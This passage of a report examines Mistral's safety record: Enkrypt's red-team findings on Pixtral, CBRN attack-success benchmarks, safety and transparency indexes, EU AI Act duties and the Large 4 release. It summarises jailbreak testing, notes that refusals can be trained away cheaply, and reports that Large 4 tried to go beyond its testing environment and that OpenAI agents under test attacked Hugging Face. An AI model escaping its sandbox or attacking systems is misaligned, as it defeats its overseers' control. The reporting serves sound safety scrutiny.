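The weapons result also reflects how often the models answered rather than how accurate their answers were. Enkrypt doesn't mention having chemists or biologists check whether the answers would work, so a confident but useless answer about a nerve agent may have counted the same as an accurate one. Its description of the test is inconsistent, listing the subjects as chemistry, biology, radiology and nuclear science in one place and as chemistry, biology and cybersecurity in another.

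Enkrypt accessed Pixtral Large through Amazon's cloud service and Pixtral 12B through Mistral's own platform. Enkrypt doesn't mention using Mistral's safety prompt or moderation service, so a deployer who used them might have got better results. The downloaded weights of Pixtral 12B don't include the prompt or the moderation service.

### How solid are the 60-fold and 40-fold differences?

Enkrypt claims that the Pixtral models were 60 times more prone to produce child-exploitation content than OpenAI's GPT-4o and a Claude model from Anthropic, and 40 times more prone to produce weapons content. It identifies the Claude model as Claude 3 Sonnet in the report's opening summary, but as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, in the main text. Enkrypt AI (2025) also names Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its press release, so it probably tested that model.

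The detailed findings in the same report give a lower figure than 40-fold, with Pixtral Large 18 times more vulnerable than the other two models on weapons. Elsewhere, Enkrypt gives a range of 18 to 40 times.

The text gives these multiples without the competitors' own rates, but those rates must have been low. Pixtral's rate can't exceed 100%, so a model 60 times less likely to fail did so on at most 1.7% of the prompts, or eight out of 500, and probably on fewer. Pixtral's rate for child exploitation was about 59% if the 68% average weights all 700 prompts equally, or 46% if it is a simple average of the rates for the two subjects. In either case, a 60-fold difference means the competitors gave four or five unsafe answers each.

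The multiple rests on only four or five answers, so four more failures by GPT-4o would have cut it roughly in half, even with Pixtral's results unchanged. The weapons multiple is also sensitive to small changes. Pixtral's 90% failure rate implies a rate of about 5% for the other models if the multiple is 18, and a little over 2% if it is 40. The absolute gap is much more reliable, because under either multiple Pixtral gave unsafe answers to most of the prompts and the other two models did so for very few.

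Enkrypt doesn't say whether it developed its attacks on one model before trying them on the others, which would make the comparison less fair. It also withheld nearly all the prompts, which is understandable given the subject but means outsiders can't repeat the test.

Enkrypt has a commercial interest in alarming results, since it sells tools for detecting, removing and monitoring AI risks. Its report recommends safety training, continuous testing, guardrails and monitoring, much of which Enkrypt sells. This is a reason to want an independent test, but it gives little reason to think the answers were invented, and Mistral did not claim that they were.

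### Mistral's reply

A Mistral spokesperson told Euronews that the company had "a zero tolerance policy on child safety" and would examine the results in detail. The spokesperson called testing for this kind of weakness essential and said that Mistral was "partnering with Thorn on the topic". Thorn is a non-profit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, and Mistral had signed up to its child-safety principles the year before.

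Thorn described the partnership differently. Davies (2025), in *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation*, reports that Thorn was not then working with Mistral on any red-teaming, although the two were in discussions. Mistral may have been running such tests alone or with someone else, but it named no other outside partner. Its reply gave no figures of its own to compare with Enkrypt's, and the part that Davies quotes did not address the weapons results.

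### Tests of later models

Enkrypt staff also wrote *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, a workshop paper from later in 2025, so it is not an independent second opinion. It is still useful because it compares ten commercial models instead of four. The researchers used 200 weapons prompts of their own and 180 from FORTRESS, an existing benchmark. Attack success rates ranged from 2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to 96% for Mistral Small, and exceeded 70% for eight of the ten models.

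Mistral again did worst, but this time many other models also did badly. A model that fails on 96% of prompts fails less than one and a half times as often as one that fails on 70%, so large multiples like those in the Pixtral report depend on which competitors a tester picks. Results also depend on the attack. Across the models, plain requests succeeded 33.8% of the time, and one of the more elaborate methods succeeded 86% of the time.

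Informal tests that an independent writer posted online in 2026 suggest that Mistral's models have since become better at refusing plain harmful requests. The writer gave a range of models 30 harmful requests from a public test set. A small Mistral model from December 2025 refused about three-quarters of them, while Mistral Small from March 2026 and Medium 3.5 refused more than nine in ten, about as many as comparable models from other developers. The writer still found the Mistral models' refusals far easier to get around than those of most of the comparable models.

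With only 30 requests, the improvement amounts to five or six answers, and the small model differs from the newer ones in size as well as age. Still, a refusal rate above 90% on plain requests makes it more likely that Mistral had begun to train its models to refuse, which may help explain why it dropped the statement that its downloadable models were "not tuned for safety". If Mistral had begun this training, it did not tell deployers.

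The Institute of the Estonian Language tested how well 60 AI systems resist Russian disinformation narratives. Miller (2026), in *Mistral AI Faces Challenges in Propaganda Resistance Ratings*, reports that all four Mistral models scored below 40% and that the best of them ranked 47th. Miller's article is a short item for investors, which is too little to support a firm conclusion. The subject still matters because a model can repeat propaganda in answer to an innocent question, and a filter for harmful requests would not catch that.

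### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. It grades leading AI companies on safety twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, was the first edition to include Mistral, which ranked last of the nine companies.

Seven academics and policy specialists graded the companies using public material and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. This evidence was organised under 37 indicators in six domains. Each reviewer gave every company a letter grade in each domain, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A. Mistral averaged 0.33, while Anthropic ranked first with 2.66, a C+.

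| Domain | Indicators | Anthropic | Z.ai | Alibaba | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | F | F | F | F |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | C- | C- | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | D- | D- | F | F |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | F | D- | F | F |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | D | D | D- | D- |
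| Overall score | 37 | 2.66 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

The Future of Life Institute's assessment uses both kinds of evidence. Most of its domains concern what a company has disclosed or set up, but the reviewers also saw safety benchmark results. The institute advises Mistral to improve its "weak safety benchmark performance", publish a full safety framework, and engage seriously with the possibility that advanced AI could escape human control. In a safety framework, a developer commits to particular tests and safeguards and states which results would stop a release. Such a framework corresponds to the eighth item on the documentation checklist, the reasons for judging a release acceptable.

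The order at the bottom of the ranking means little. DeepSeek leads Mistral by 0.14 points, and if the seven reviewers count equally, one of them could close that gap by grading Mistral one letter higher throughout. The reviewers' individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how far they agreed.

Mistral's place among the weakest companies is more robust. Its grade isn't higher than any other company's in any of the six domains, so on these letter grades no change in the domains' weights would move it ahead of anyone. Removing the existential safety domain would not help Mistral either, though someone might suspect that an organisation worried about human extinction had tilted the index by including it. Six of the nine companies got an F in that domain.

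The evidence cutoff for this edition was 3 June 2026, so the reviewers could not consider Shieldstral, which Mistral released in August, or anything it published with Large 4 in October. Earlier editions came out in July and in November or December, so the next is probably due at the end of 2026.

### Does the index penalise open weights?

Mistral told AFP, the French news agency, that the grading scheme suits closed models and "penalises open-weight models". It said companies using open-weight models decide how to calibrate and deploy them, and can build the safety controls they need. AFP pointed out that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, which all ranked above Mistral, also publish the weights of many models.

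This answers only part of the objection. It shows that a company can publish weights without finishing last, but a penalty for doing so could still have lowered the rankings of all four companies, which hold four of the bottom five places. A bias against open weights would produce that result, but so would these companies doing less about safety or writing less about it.

The Chinese companies' lead is also a poor measure of their own safety efforts. The Future of Life Institute says their ratings largely reflect regulation in China, and that none of the three has published a safety framework. Mistral told AFP that it complies with the EU's AI law.

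The grades for single domains are a better test for bias against open weights than the ranking. Such a bias would most plausibly show up under current harms, where a developer can do well by running filters on its own servers and downloaded weights come with none. Yet Z.ai and Alibaba, which publish weights, got a passable C- there, not far below the C that OpenAI and Google DeepMind received and well above the F of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The institute said Alibaba's benchmark results were stronger than it had expected.

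In other domains, open weights seem irrelevant. A developer can write a safety framework, explain who has the authority to stop a release, and give employees a way to report concerns, whether or not anyone can download its models. It can also test a model before release and publish the results, as OpenAI did with its open-weight gpt-oss.

Mistral's point about deployers resembles Mensch's 2023 argument and has the same weakness, since Mistral loses points on the index partly for not telling deployers how its models behave.

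Mistral could have made this case in the questionnaire. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told AFP that the institute had contacted Mistral many times and that Mistral, unlike most of the companies, had decided not to answer. A company is free to ignore a questionnaire from a campaigning organisation whose methods it distrusts. But the reviewers then had only public information, and Mistral may be doing safety work that earned it no credit, so the F grades are best read as a judgement on what outsiders could find out by June 2026.

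### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models and several other universities run an index that measures only disclosure. They award zero or one point on each of 100 indicators, from the sources of training data to the ways people use the model. Mistral scored 55 in 2024 and 18 in 2025, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives the same 37-point drop, which was the largest for any company assessed in both years and left Mistral 11th of 13.

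Some of this drop reflects changes in how the researchers measured. They revised the indicators for 2025 and made several harder to satisfy, and the average score fell from 58 to 40. Mistral submitted its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers had to collect the information themselves. In 2024, companies used these reports to disclose information for the first time on an average of about 17 indicators each.

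Anthropic was scored on the same new indicators and also left the researchers to write its report, but it lost only five points. These two changes therefore can't explain most of Mistral's 37-point fall, unless Mistral had depended on its 2024 report far more than Anthropic did.

The choice of model probably also lowered Mistral's score. In 2025 the researchers scored each company on a flagship model, and for Mistral they used Medium 3, whose weights it had not released. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) shows that the five developers with open-weight flagships outscored the eight others on average in every part of the index. Mistral scored no points for basic facts such as Medium 3's size and architecture, though it routinely publishes such facts for its downloadable models.

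Developers of open-weight models tend to score higher in this index, and Mistral scored poorly with a closed model, which is relevant to its complaint about the other index. Open-weight developers don't always score well, though. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, while IBM scored 95 with an open-weight model, the highest score in the index's history.

Mistral's score would still have been low if it had released the weights of Medium 3. The company received no points on the 34 indicators about the resources used to build the model, 20 of which concern training data. Mistral states in its help pages, "We do not communicate on our training datasets." It kept to this policy with an open-weight flagship, Large 3, released in December 2025. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* records downloadable weights but no information about the data for either stage of training.

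### The points for safety

Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* explains the score on each indicator. Mistral scored zero on all ten indicators that closely match the documentation checklist. These cover which risks the developer considered, whether it tested for them, who outside the company evaluated the model, what training it used to reduce the risks, how well that training worked, and what level of risk would block a release. Mistral did earn the point for testing capabilities, with 14 benchmark results for Medium 3.

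For seven of the ten indicators, the researchers also give the point to a developer that plainly states it does not follow the practice in question, for instance that no outside group evaluated the model before release or that it has no risk thresholds. Mistral's sentence about models that "are not tuned for safety" was such an admission, but it appeared on a page about downloadable models, and Medium 3 was not downloadable.

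| What the indicator asks about Medium 3 | Mistral's point | Would a plain "no" have earned it? |
|---|---|---|
| Results of risk tests | 0 | No |
| Outside evaluators before release | 0 | Yes |
| Safety measures in training | 0 | Yes |
| Effect of those measures | 0 | Yes |
| Risk thresholds for release | 0 | Yes |
| Safeguards offered to developers | 1 | Yes |
| Rewards for people who report flaws | 1 | Yes |
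| Legal protection for good-faith testers | 1 | Yes |

Mistral got credit for its safety prompt and its advice to developers. Three of its 18 points came from its terms of service, which prohibited users from bypassing its moderation or carrying out "any vulnerability, penetration, or similar testing" of its products. The researchers had asked whether Mistral rewards people who find flaws in its models, has a process for reporting them, and protects good-faith testers from legal action. They took the terms as a clear no to all three questions and awarded the points because the index rewards clarity, not the policy itself.

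That prohibition applies to Mistral's hosted products. Read literally, it could cover much of the testing that outsiders would want to do on them, including tests like Enkrypt's. The Apache 2.0 licence on many of Mistral's downloadable models contains no such restriction, so researchers can run those models on their own machines, try whatever attacks they choose, and publish the results without asking Mistral.

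## What must Mistral document under EU law and its own commitments?

Mistral could decline to answer the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire and leave its transparency report to the Stanford researchers, but the EU's AI Act is binding. Since 2 August 2025, companies that put new general-purpose AI models on the European market have had to document them, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine companies that fail to do so.

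The Act calls such a company a provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for every token, two to run the model and four to calculate how to adjust the weights. Mistral 7B would therefore have crossed that threshold after about 2.4 trillion tokens. The person who first copied it to Hugging Face guessed that Mistral had used up to eight trillion, so even Mistral's first model probably counts.

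The method of release makes little difference. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on these rules give examples of placing a model on the market, including offering it through an API, uploading it to a public repository and supplying a physical copy. Magnet links aren't among the examples, but it would be hard to argue that a first release by torrent doesn't place a model on the market. A developer that uploads its model to another company's site, such as Hugging Face, remains the provider.

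### What goes to the regulator, to deployers and to the public

Article 53 sets duties for all general-purpose models, and Article 55 adds more for the most capable ones, called systemic-risk models. The table is based on the European Commission's *Article 53*, an online copy of the law, and the Commission's FAQ.

| What the provider prepares | Who receives it | Does the open-source exemption remove the duty? |
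|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation: architecture, training, data, computing power, energy use, evaluation results | The AI Office, on request | Yes |
| Documentation for integrators: intended tasks, capabilities, limits, technical requirements, data | Companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Nobody in particular; the provider has to have one | No |
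| Summary of the training content | The public | No |
| Risk assessments, adversarial tests and incident reports (systemic-risk models only) | The AI Office | No |

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, must keep the technical documentation confidential, so a provider can comply fully without the public learning anything from it. The summary of training content is the only document in the table that a provider must publish, and it is not about safety.

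The technical documentation must include the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policies, release date, method of distribution and number of parameters, among other things, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Providers must supply this information "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, so a small model can have less documentation than a large one.

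The provider must give deployers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and must do so without waiting for a request. This corresponds to the first item on the documentation checklist, intended use and limits. If the provider fails to do this, a company that builds on the model can file a reasoned complaint with the AI Office.

The other checklist items are less well covered. Article 53 requires the regulator's file to include the results of a model's evaluation, but it doesn't name refusal rates or any other safety test. A provider that never measured how often its model refuses harmful requests has no refusal rate to include.

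Article 55 comes much closer to the checklist. Providers of systemic-risk models must:

- evaluate the model with standardised methods, which includes carrying out and documenting adversarial tests
- assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks with a significant effect on the EU market through their reach or their harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
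- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack and theft

The first two cover much of what the checklist includes on dangerous capabilities, red-teaming and safeguards. The last does little for an open-weight model once the developer has published the weights, because anyone can then download them without having to steal them. But it still matters before release, especially if the developer has promised to finish outside testing first.

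### New models and older ones

These duties applied immediately to models that reached the market on or after 2 August 2025, including Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for older models, which include the torrent releases, Magistral and the first Voxtral models.

The Commission does not expect providers to retrain old models or make them unlearn data where that is impossible or disproportionately difficult. If a provider no longer has some information about the training data, it can explain the gap in its copyright policy and training summary. This may help Mistral with its 2023 models, although losing records is different from preferring not to disclose them.

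These duties already applied in the first year, but the Commission could not yet fine breaches of them. Since August 2026 the maximum fine has been 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Mistral would now take a legal risk if it released a comparable new model the way it released Mixtral 8x7B, with only a magnet link and no documentation for three days. During that time, the model would lack a public training summary and the information Mistral needs to claim the open-source exemption.

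### What the open-source exemption covers

The exemption removes the first two duties in the table. A third exemption, from appointing a representative in the EU, is irrelevant to a French company. To qualify, a model has to meet four conditions:

1. Its licence lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it.
2. The provider doesn't make money from granting that access.
3. The weights are public, together with information about the architecture and how to use the model.
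4. It is not a systemic-risk model.

The Commission specifies in its guidelines that the information on use required by the third condition should cover at least the kinds of input and output, the capabilities and the limitations. It doesn't specify that limitations must include safety problems, so the card for Large 3, which lists only performance and hardware limitations, might be enough. The card for Medium 3.5 states no limitations, so it is harder to defend unless Mistral describes them elsewhere.

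The exemption rests on the idea that a model is already transparent if its weights, architecture and instructions are public. This is only partly true for safety. Someone with the weights can test how a model behaves, but cannot learn from them what the developer tested or why it considered the release acceptable. The Commission recognises that weights also reveal little about training data and copyright, so the exemption does not remove the last two duties for ordinary models.

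People who modify an open-weight model rarely take on any of these duties. Under the guidelines, they become providers only if the change is significant, and the suggested threshold is more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that would be about 3.3 × 10^24. The few dozen training steps that can undo a model's refusals use far less compute than this, so a person who publishes a version with its safeguards removed would normally not have to provide any documentation under these articles.

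### Does Large 4's licence qualify?

Mistral released Large 3 under Apache 2.0, which easily meets the Commission's conditions. Large 4 uses the Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License, which news.at describes as a modified MIT licence. Companies may train the model further and use it commercially, but anyone offering it to others as a service needs a separate commercial licence from Mistral.

This restriction very probably disqualifies it. Under the guidelines, a free and open-source licence cannot require users "to obtain separate commercial licences for specific use cases", and hosting a model for customers is such a use case. The restriction also makes the second condition harder to meet, because the Commission considers a model monetised when its provider allows some uses for free and charges for others, such as commercial use or use above a certain scale.

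The guidelines allow a licence to restrict uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restriction is proportionate and doesn't single out particular users. Mistral could argue that hosted access to a model with strong cyber skills poses such a risk. But the clause looks like protection for Mistral's own hosting business, because a company that pays for the commercial licence may host the model. The law firm Slaughter and May also reads the guidelines as expecting the original provider not to use its intellectual property to restrict use.

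Medium 3.5 has a similar problem, since its modified MIT licence makes exceptions for companies with large revenue. The Commission's examples of disqualifying terms also include a restriction that applies once a user passes a certain size, although that example uses monthly users rather than revenue.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so Mistral would take a risk by relying on a more lenient reading.

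Mistral opened Large 4 to the public through its API on 6 October 2026 and wrote in its changelog that day that the weights were "coming soon". Until the weights appeared on 29 October, the model could not have met the third condition under any licence.

Mistral most likely has to keep a file for the regulator and give documentation to the companies that build on Large 4. No licence exempts a systemic-risk model from these duties, and if Large 4 isn't one, its licence probably doesn't qualify it for an exemption.

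### The Code of Practice

The EU published a voluntary Code of Practice on 10 July 2025 to help providers show that they comply with the AI Act. Mistral was among the initial signatories, according to MLex's *AI Act’s code of practice as official compliance tool confirmed* (2025). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) still lists it as a signatory.

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but the Commission lists Mistral as a signatory with no such restriction. Signatories to the transparency chapter commit to drawing up model documentation and keeping it up to date, and the Commission supplies a form for this. The documentation goes to the same recipients as under Article 53, so signing did not oblige Mistral to publish it.

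The safety and security chapter is much more demanding. A signatory must write a safety framework and a report on each systemic-risk model. Each report must explain why the signatory considers the remaining risks acceptable, which is the eighth item on the documentation checklist. The signatory sends the framework and reports to the AI Office and publishes summaries where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

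However, this chapter applies only to providers of systemic-risk models, and its drafters assumed there would be only about 5 to 15 of them. If none of Mistral's models is in that category, the company's signature commits it to very little on safety, though a provider may choose to follow the chapter anyway.

Signing the Code has practical advantages. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code, while other providers must show compliance by other means and may receive more requests for information. Until August 2026, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet implemented all of it as acting in good faith. According to the Code, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the law.

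### The Seoul commitments

Mistral had made a broader promise before the Code existed, as one of 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In this voluntary agreement, announced by the British and South Korean governments, the companies agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to describe how they would assess severe risks and at what point a risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point.

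The Seoul promise applies regardless of how the EU classifies a model, and it explicitly calls for publication, so it should have led Mistral to publish more than the Code did. In July 2026, more than a year after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute was still advising Mistral to publish a "full" safety framework. The word "full" suggests that the institute's reviewers had found at most a partial one.

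### Mistral's governance pages

Mistral keeps its compliance information in the legal section of its website. ConductAtlas captured a version from September 2026 with a menu called "AI Governance", divided into AI models and AI systems. Each model family has a page with release dates, retirement dates and a classification.

| Model | Release date | Type, in Mistral's terms | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
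| Medium 3.0 | 7 May 2025 | Base model | General Purpose AI Model |
| Medium 3.1 | 12 August 2025 | Update | General Purpose AI Model |
| Large 3.0 Base | 2 December 2025 | Base model | General Purpose AI Model |
| Large 3.0 Instruct | 2 December 2025 | Model version | General Purpose AI Model |
| Medium 3.5 | 29 April 2026 | Model version | General Purpose AI Model |

Mistral AI's web page *Mistral Large 3.0* offers a compressed file labelled as the latest documentation. A deployer cannot answer any of the eight checklist questions from the page alone and has to download the file to learn anything about the model's behaviour. A copy of the company's *Mistral Medium 3.0* page, which also covers Medium 3.5, shows no documentation file.

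Mistral deserves some credit for offering a file for Large 3, which may well be exempt from both kinds of documentation because it has an Apache 2.0 licence and public weights. Documentation is harder to find for Medium 3.5, whose licence makes the exemption doubtful.

Mistral must publish a summary of Large 3's training data, because the exemption doesn't cover the summary and the model came out after the rules took effect. The European Open Source AI Index recorded no training data information for Large 3, though it may have overlooked a summary or judged it not detailed enough to count. Still, Mistral's policy of not discussing its training datasets is hard to reconcile with this legal duty.

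The type column could also have legal consequences. The Commission applies the August 2027 deadline to older models "throughout their entire lifecycle". Medium 3.0 came out before the rules took effect. Mistral lists 3.1 and 3.5 under the same family, but that doesn't show whether it developed Medium 3.5 from 3.0 or trained it from scratch. If it developed 3.5 from 3.0, Mistral could argue that it has until August 2027 to document it. If it trained 3.5 from scratch, 3.5 is a new model and the duties applied from its release.

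### Has Large 4 crossed the systemic-risk threshold?

The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that total or learning that it will. News.at found no classification of Large 4 in Mistral's documents, so outsiders can only estimate whether it qualifies.

One estimate starts from the size of the model. Large 4 has about a trillion parameters but uses about 52 billion of them for each token. At six operations per active parameter and token, it would reach 10^25 after:

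10^25 / (6 × 52 × 10^9) ≈ 3.2 × 10^13 tokens

That is about 32 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on roughly 36 trillion in 2025, so a large developer could plausibly use this many.

The other estimate starts from the hardware. Mistral AI trained Large 3 on 3,000 of NVIDIA's H200 chips. Suppose that it trained Large 4 for 60 days on 3,800 newer chips, each capable of 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second and doing useful work 35% of the time. Sixty days is about 5.2 million seconds, so the total is:

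3,800 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 5.2 × 10^6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25

These inputs are assumptions, and the result is sensitive to them. On this hardware, training would cross the threshold after about 35 days. A 60-day run would stay below it if the chips did useful work less than 20% of the time.

The two estimates are also hard to reconcile. If all of the 1.7 × 10^25 operations had gone into ordinary training, Large 4 would have processed about 55 trillion tokens, which is a lot even for a large developer. The hardware estimate may be too high, or Mistral may have used part of the computing power for other stages.

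Some of those stages count towards the threshold. Under the guidelines, a provider must count the computation used to generate private training data, even for examples it later discards. If a model writes 100 answers and the provider trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. Safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger model that the new one imitates don't count.

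Large 4 therefore plausibly crossed the threshold, but neither estimate is conclusive. Mistral would have a much more accurate figure, since the Commission expects providers to estimate their own to within 30%.

Similar doubts apply to earlier models. LexisNexis (2025) reported an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that Mistral Large 2, from 2024, had already passed 10^25. If Medium 3.5 uses all of its 128 billion weights for every token, training it on about 13 trillion tokens would have been enough to reach 10^25. Mistral labels it a "General Purpose AI Model", which most naturally means that the company doesn't consider it a systemic-risk model. But every systemic-risk model is also a general-purpose model, so the label doesn't rule out systemic risk.

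A provider whose model crosses the threshold can still argue that it doesn't match the capabilities of the most advanced models, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply. Mistral would have a reasonable case with Large 4, since its own model card places the model behind open models from China on a general capability index. But Mistral acknowledges that the model could make real cyberattacks easier, which is the kind of risk Article 55 is meant to address.

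### Did the Commission question Mistral?

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. If Mistral received a request, whether it included those questions would indicate whether the Commission considers any of Mistral's models to pose systemic risk.

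It is not public whether Mistral received the request. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, would not name the recipients, and Mistral did not immediately respond to Euractiv for its article *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta didn't either, so Mistral's silence is little indication of whether it was a recipient. A week later the Commission said there were more than thirty recipients but still withheld the list, according to Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). The names were still undisclosed on 11 October, when Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was reviewing the replies.

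Whether Mistral received a request would not show whether it had broken the law. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had skipped some providers because it was already in close contact with them. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal enquiries. Mistral would be an obvious candidate for those questions, given what it has published about its training data.

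The safety questions covered how developers protect against theft, what access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Mistral could answer the question about monitoring for its API, but it cannot monitor people who run Large 4 on their own machines.

The Commission's strongest powers let it order a provider to reduce a model's risks or recall the model from the market, but a recall would not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

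## How did Mistral release Large 4 in October 2026?

On 6 October 2026, Mistral published a long announcement of Large 4, its largest model, and opened a moderated preview through its API. It released the weights 23 days later, on 29 October. In the meantime, outside organisations tested the model and Mistral continued training it. Mistral had used the opposite order for Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023, when people could download the model three days before the company explained it.

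### From the preview to the weights

In its 6 October announcement, Mistral promised to release the weights by the end of the month. Until then, it was red-teaming the model with "cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners, and state authorities", who would get "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe’s AI ambitions* gave the planned date as 27 October. Mistral released the weights on 29 October, two days after that date but within the deadline it had announced.

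Two levels of access make sense for a model whose weights will soon be public. Ordinary customers used the moderated API, while testers had a version closer to what anyone could run after the weights were released. Mistral may have switched off a filter for the testers, trained a version that refuses less, or done both. Only a version trained to refuse less would show what the model does once someone has removed its refusals.

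The model was also still changing. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* quotes Mistral as saying that the reinforcement learning behind the preview was "still in flight". Three more weeks of it raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line tasks, from 28% to 41%. A tester who finished in the first week had therefore examined a weaker model than the one people later downloaded. It is not public whether the testers tried the later versions.

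Large 4's cyber skills changed less between the preview and the release. On 29 October, Mistral wrote of "massive improvements" in coding and defensive cybersecurity, but the model's score on the Cyber Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm, rose only from 50 to 51. The index averages three tests. In one of them, CyberGym-E2E, a model has to find, reproduce and patch real flaws in open-source software. The preview scored 82% on this test (Tom's Hardware, *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*), and the released version scored 79% (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*), so the other two scores must have risen overall. The testers' findings about the preview's cyber skills probably still applied to the final weights.

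### Who tested the model, and could they have stopped the release?

Stanciuc notes that Mistral describes the early testers only as governments and enterprises, but Mistral does name one of them, Booz Allen, an American consulting firm with a large security business. In a statement that Mistral published with the weights, Booz Allen said it had tested Large 4 on its own benchmark for finding flaws in source code. It reported that the model found about the same share of the flaws as other leading cyber models, at an attractive cost. This result is useful to a company choosing a tool for its defenders, but the benchmark did not measure how much the model would help an attacker.

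ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is another possible tester. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, Mistral says the agency is testing open and closed models to understand their cyber capabilities. This doesn't establish that ENISA tested Large 4 before the release or gave Mistral any results.

The public feedback was about performance. Testers wanted more control over how long the model thinks, so Mistral added two shorter reasoning modes and made the longest one more efficient. CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* also reported that the testing had helped improve performance. No known published account describes which attacks the testers tried, how often the model helped them, or what Mistral fixed as a result.

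Until 29 October, a serious finding could still have led Mistral to retrain the model, postpone the weights or offer Large 4 only through its API. But Mistral had announced a deadline while testing was under way, and it is not known to have named any result that would have made it wait. ITPro reported that the weights would follow once security tests were complete, which suggested that the release depended on the results, but Mistral itself promised only to keep red-teaming until the release. As far as is known, the testers could advise Mistral but could not block the release.

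Mistral did disclose one safety finding, in an interview with Reuters. Pierre Stock, its vice president of science, said the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment. He said Mistral had expected this and had been able to prevent it, Cybernews reported. The attempt could have been anything from a request to a blocked web address to a search for flaws in the software that confined the model, and these call for quite different precautions.

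OpenAI agents under test had already attacked Hugging Face, which now hosts Large 4's weights, that summer, according to Boursorama's *Orange Cyberdefense annonce un partenariat avec Mistral sur la cybersécurité*. Companies that let Large 4 run commands on their own machines have to confine it themselves, and a description of what it tried would help them.

### How Mistral measured refusals

Mistral reported an average refusal rate of 96.6% on malicious cyber requests. It used the cyber-related prompts from three existing benchmarks:

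- **StrongREJECT** has 313 harmful requests on many subjects and a scoring guide for judging the answers.
- **JailbreakBench** combines harmful requests with methods for getting around a model's refusals.
- **AgentHarm** gives the model software tools and asks it to carry out a harmful task, where the other two mostly ask for text.

AgentHarm is the most relevant of the three to Large 4, which Mistral promotes for agents that work through long tasks by themselves. An agent may break into a server itself instead of only telling the user how.

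| Model | Developer | Average refusal of harmful cyber requests |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 96.6% |
| Mistral Large 4, preview | Mistral | 95% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 51% |

Mistral published refusal figures for Large 4 from before and after a round of reinforcement learning, a comparison missing from its Magistral paper. Three weeks of training for coding and security work did not noticeably reduce how often the model refused openly malicious requests.

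The lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro is far too large to be due to chance, but the 2.6-percentage-point lead over Kimi K3 may well be. If the three benchmarks contain 100 cyber prompts in total, that lead amounts to two or three answers. Even with 300 prompts, chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

Mistral calls the result "the highest we measure among open models", and its chart covers four rivals. The chart omits MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which both scored higher than Large 4 on the Cyber Index in the same post. Those two would have been the most useful comparisons, because a refusal prevents more harm when the model could have done the task well.

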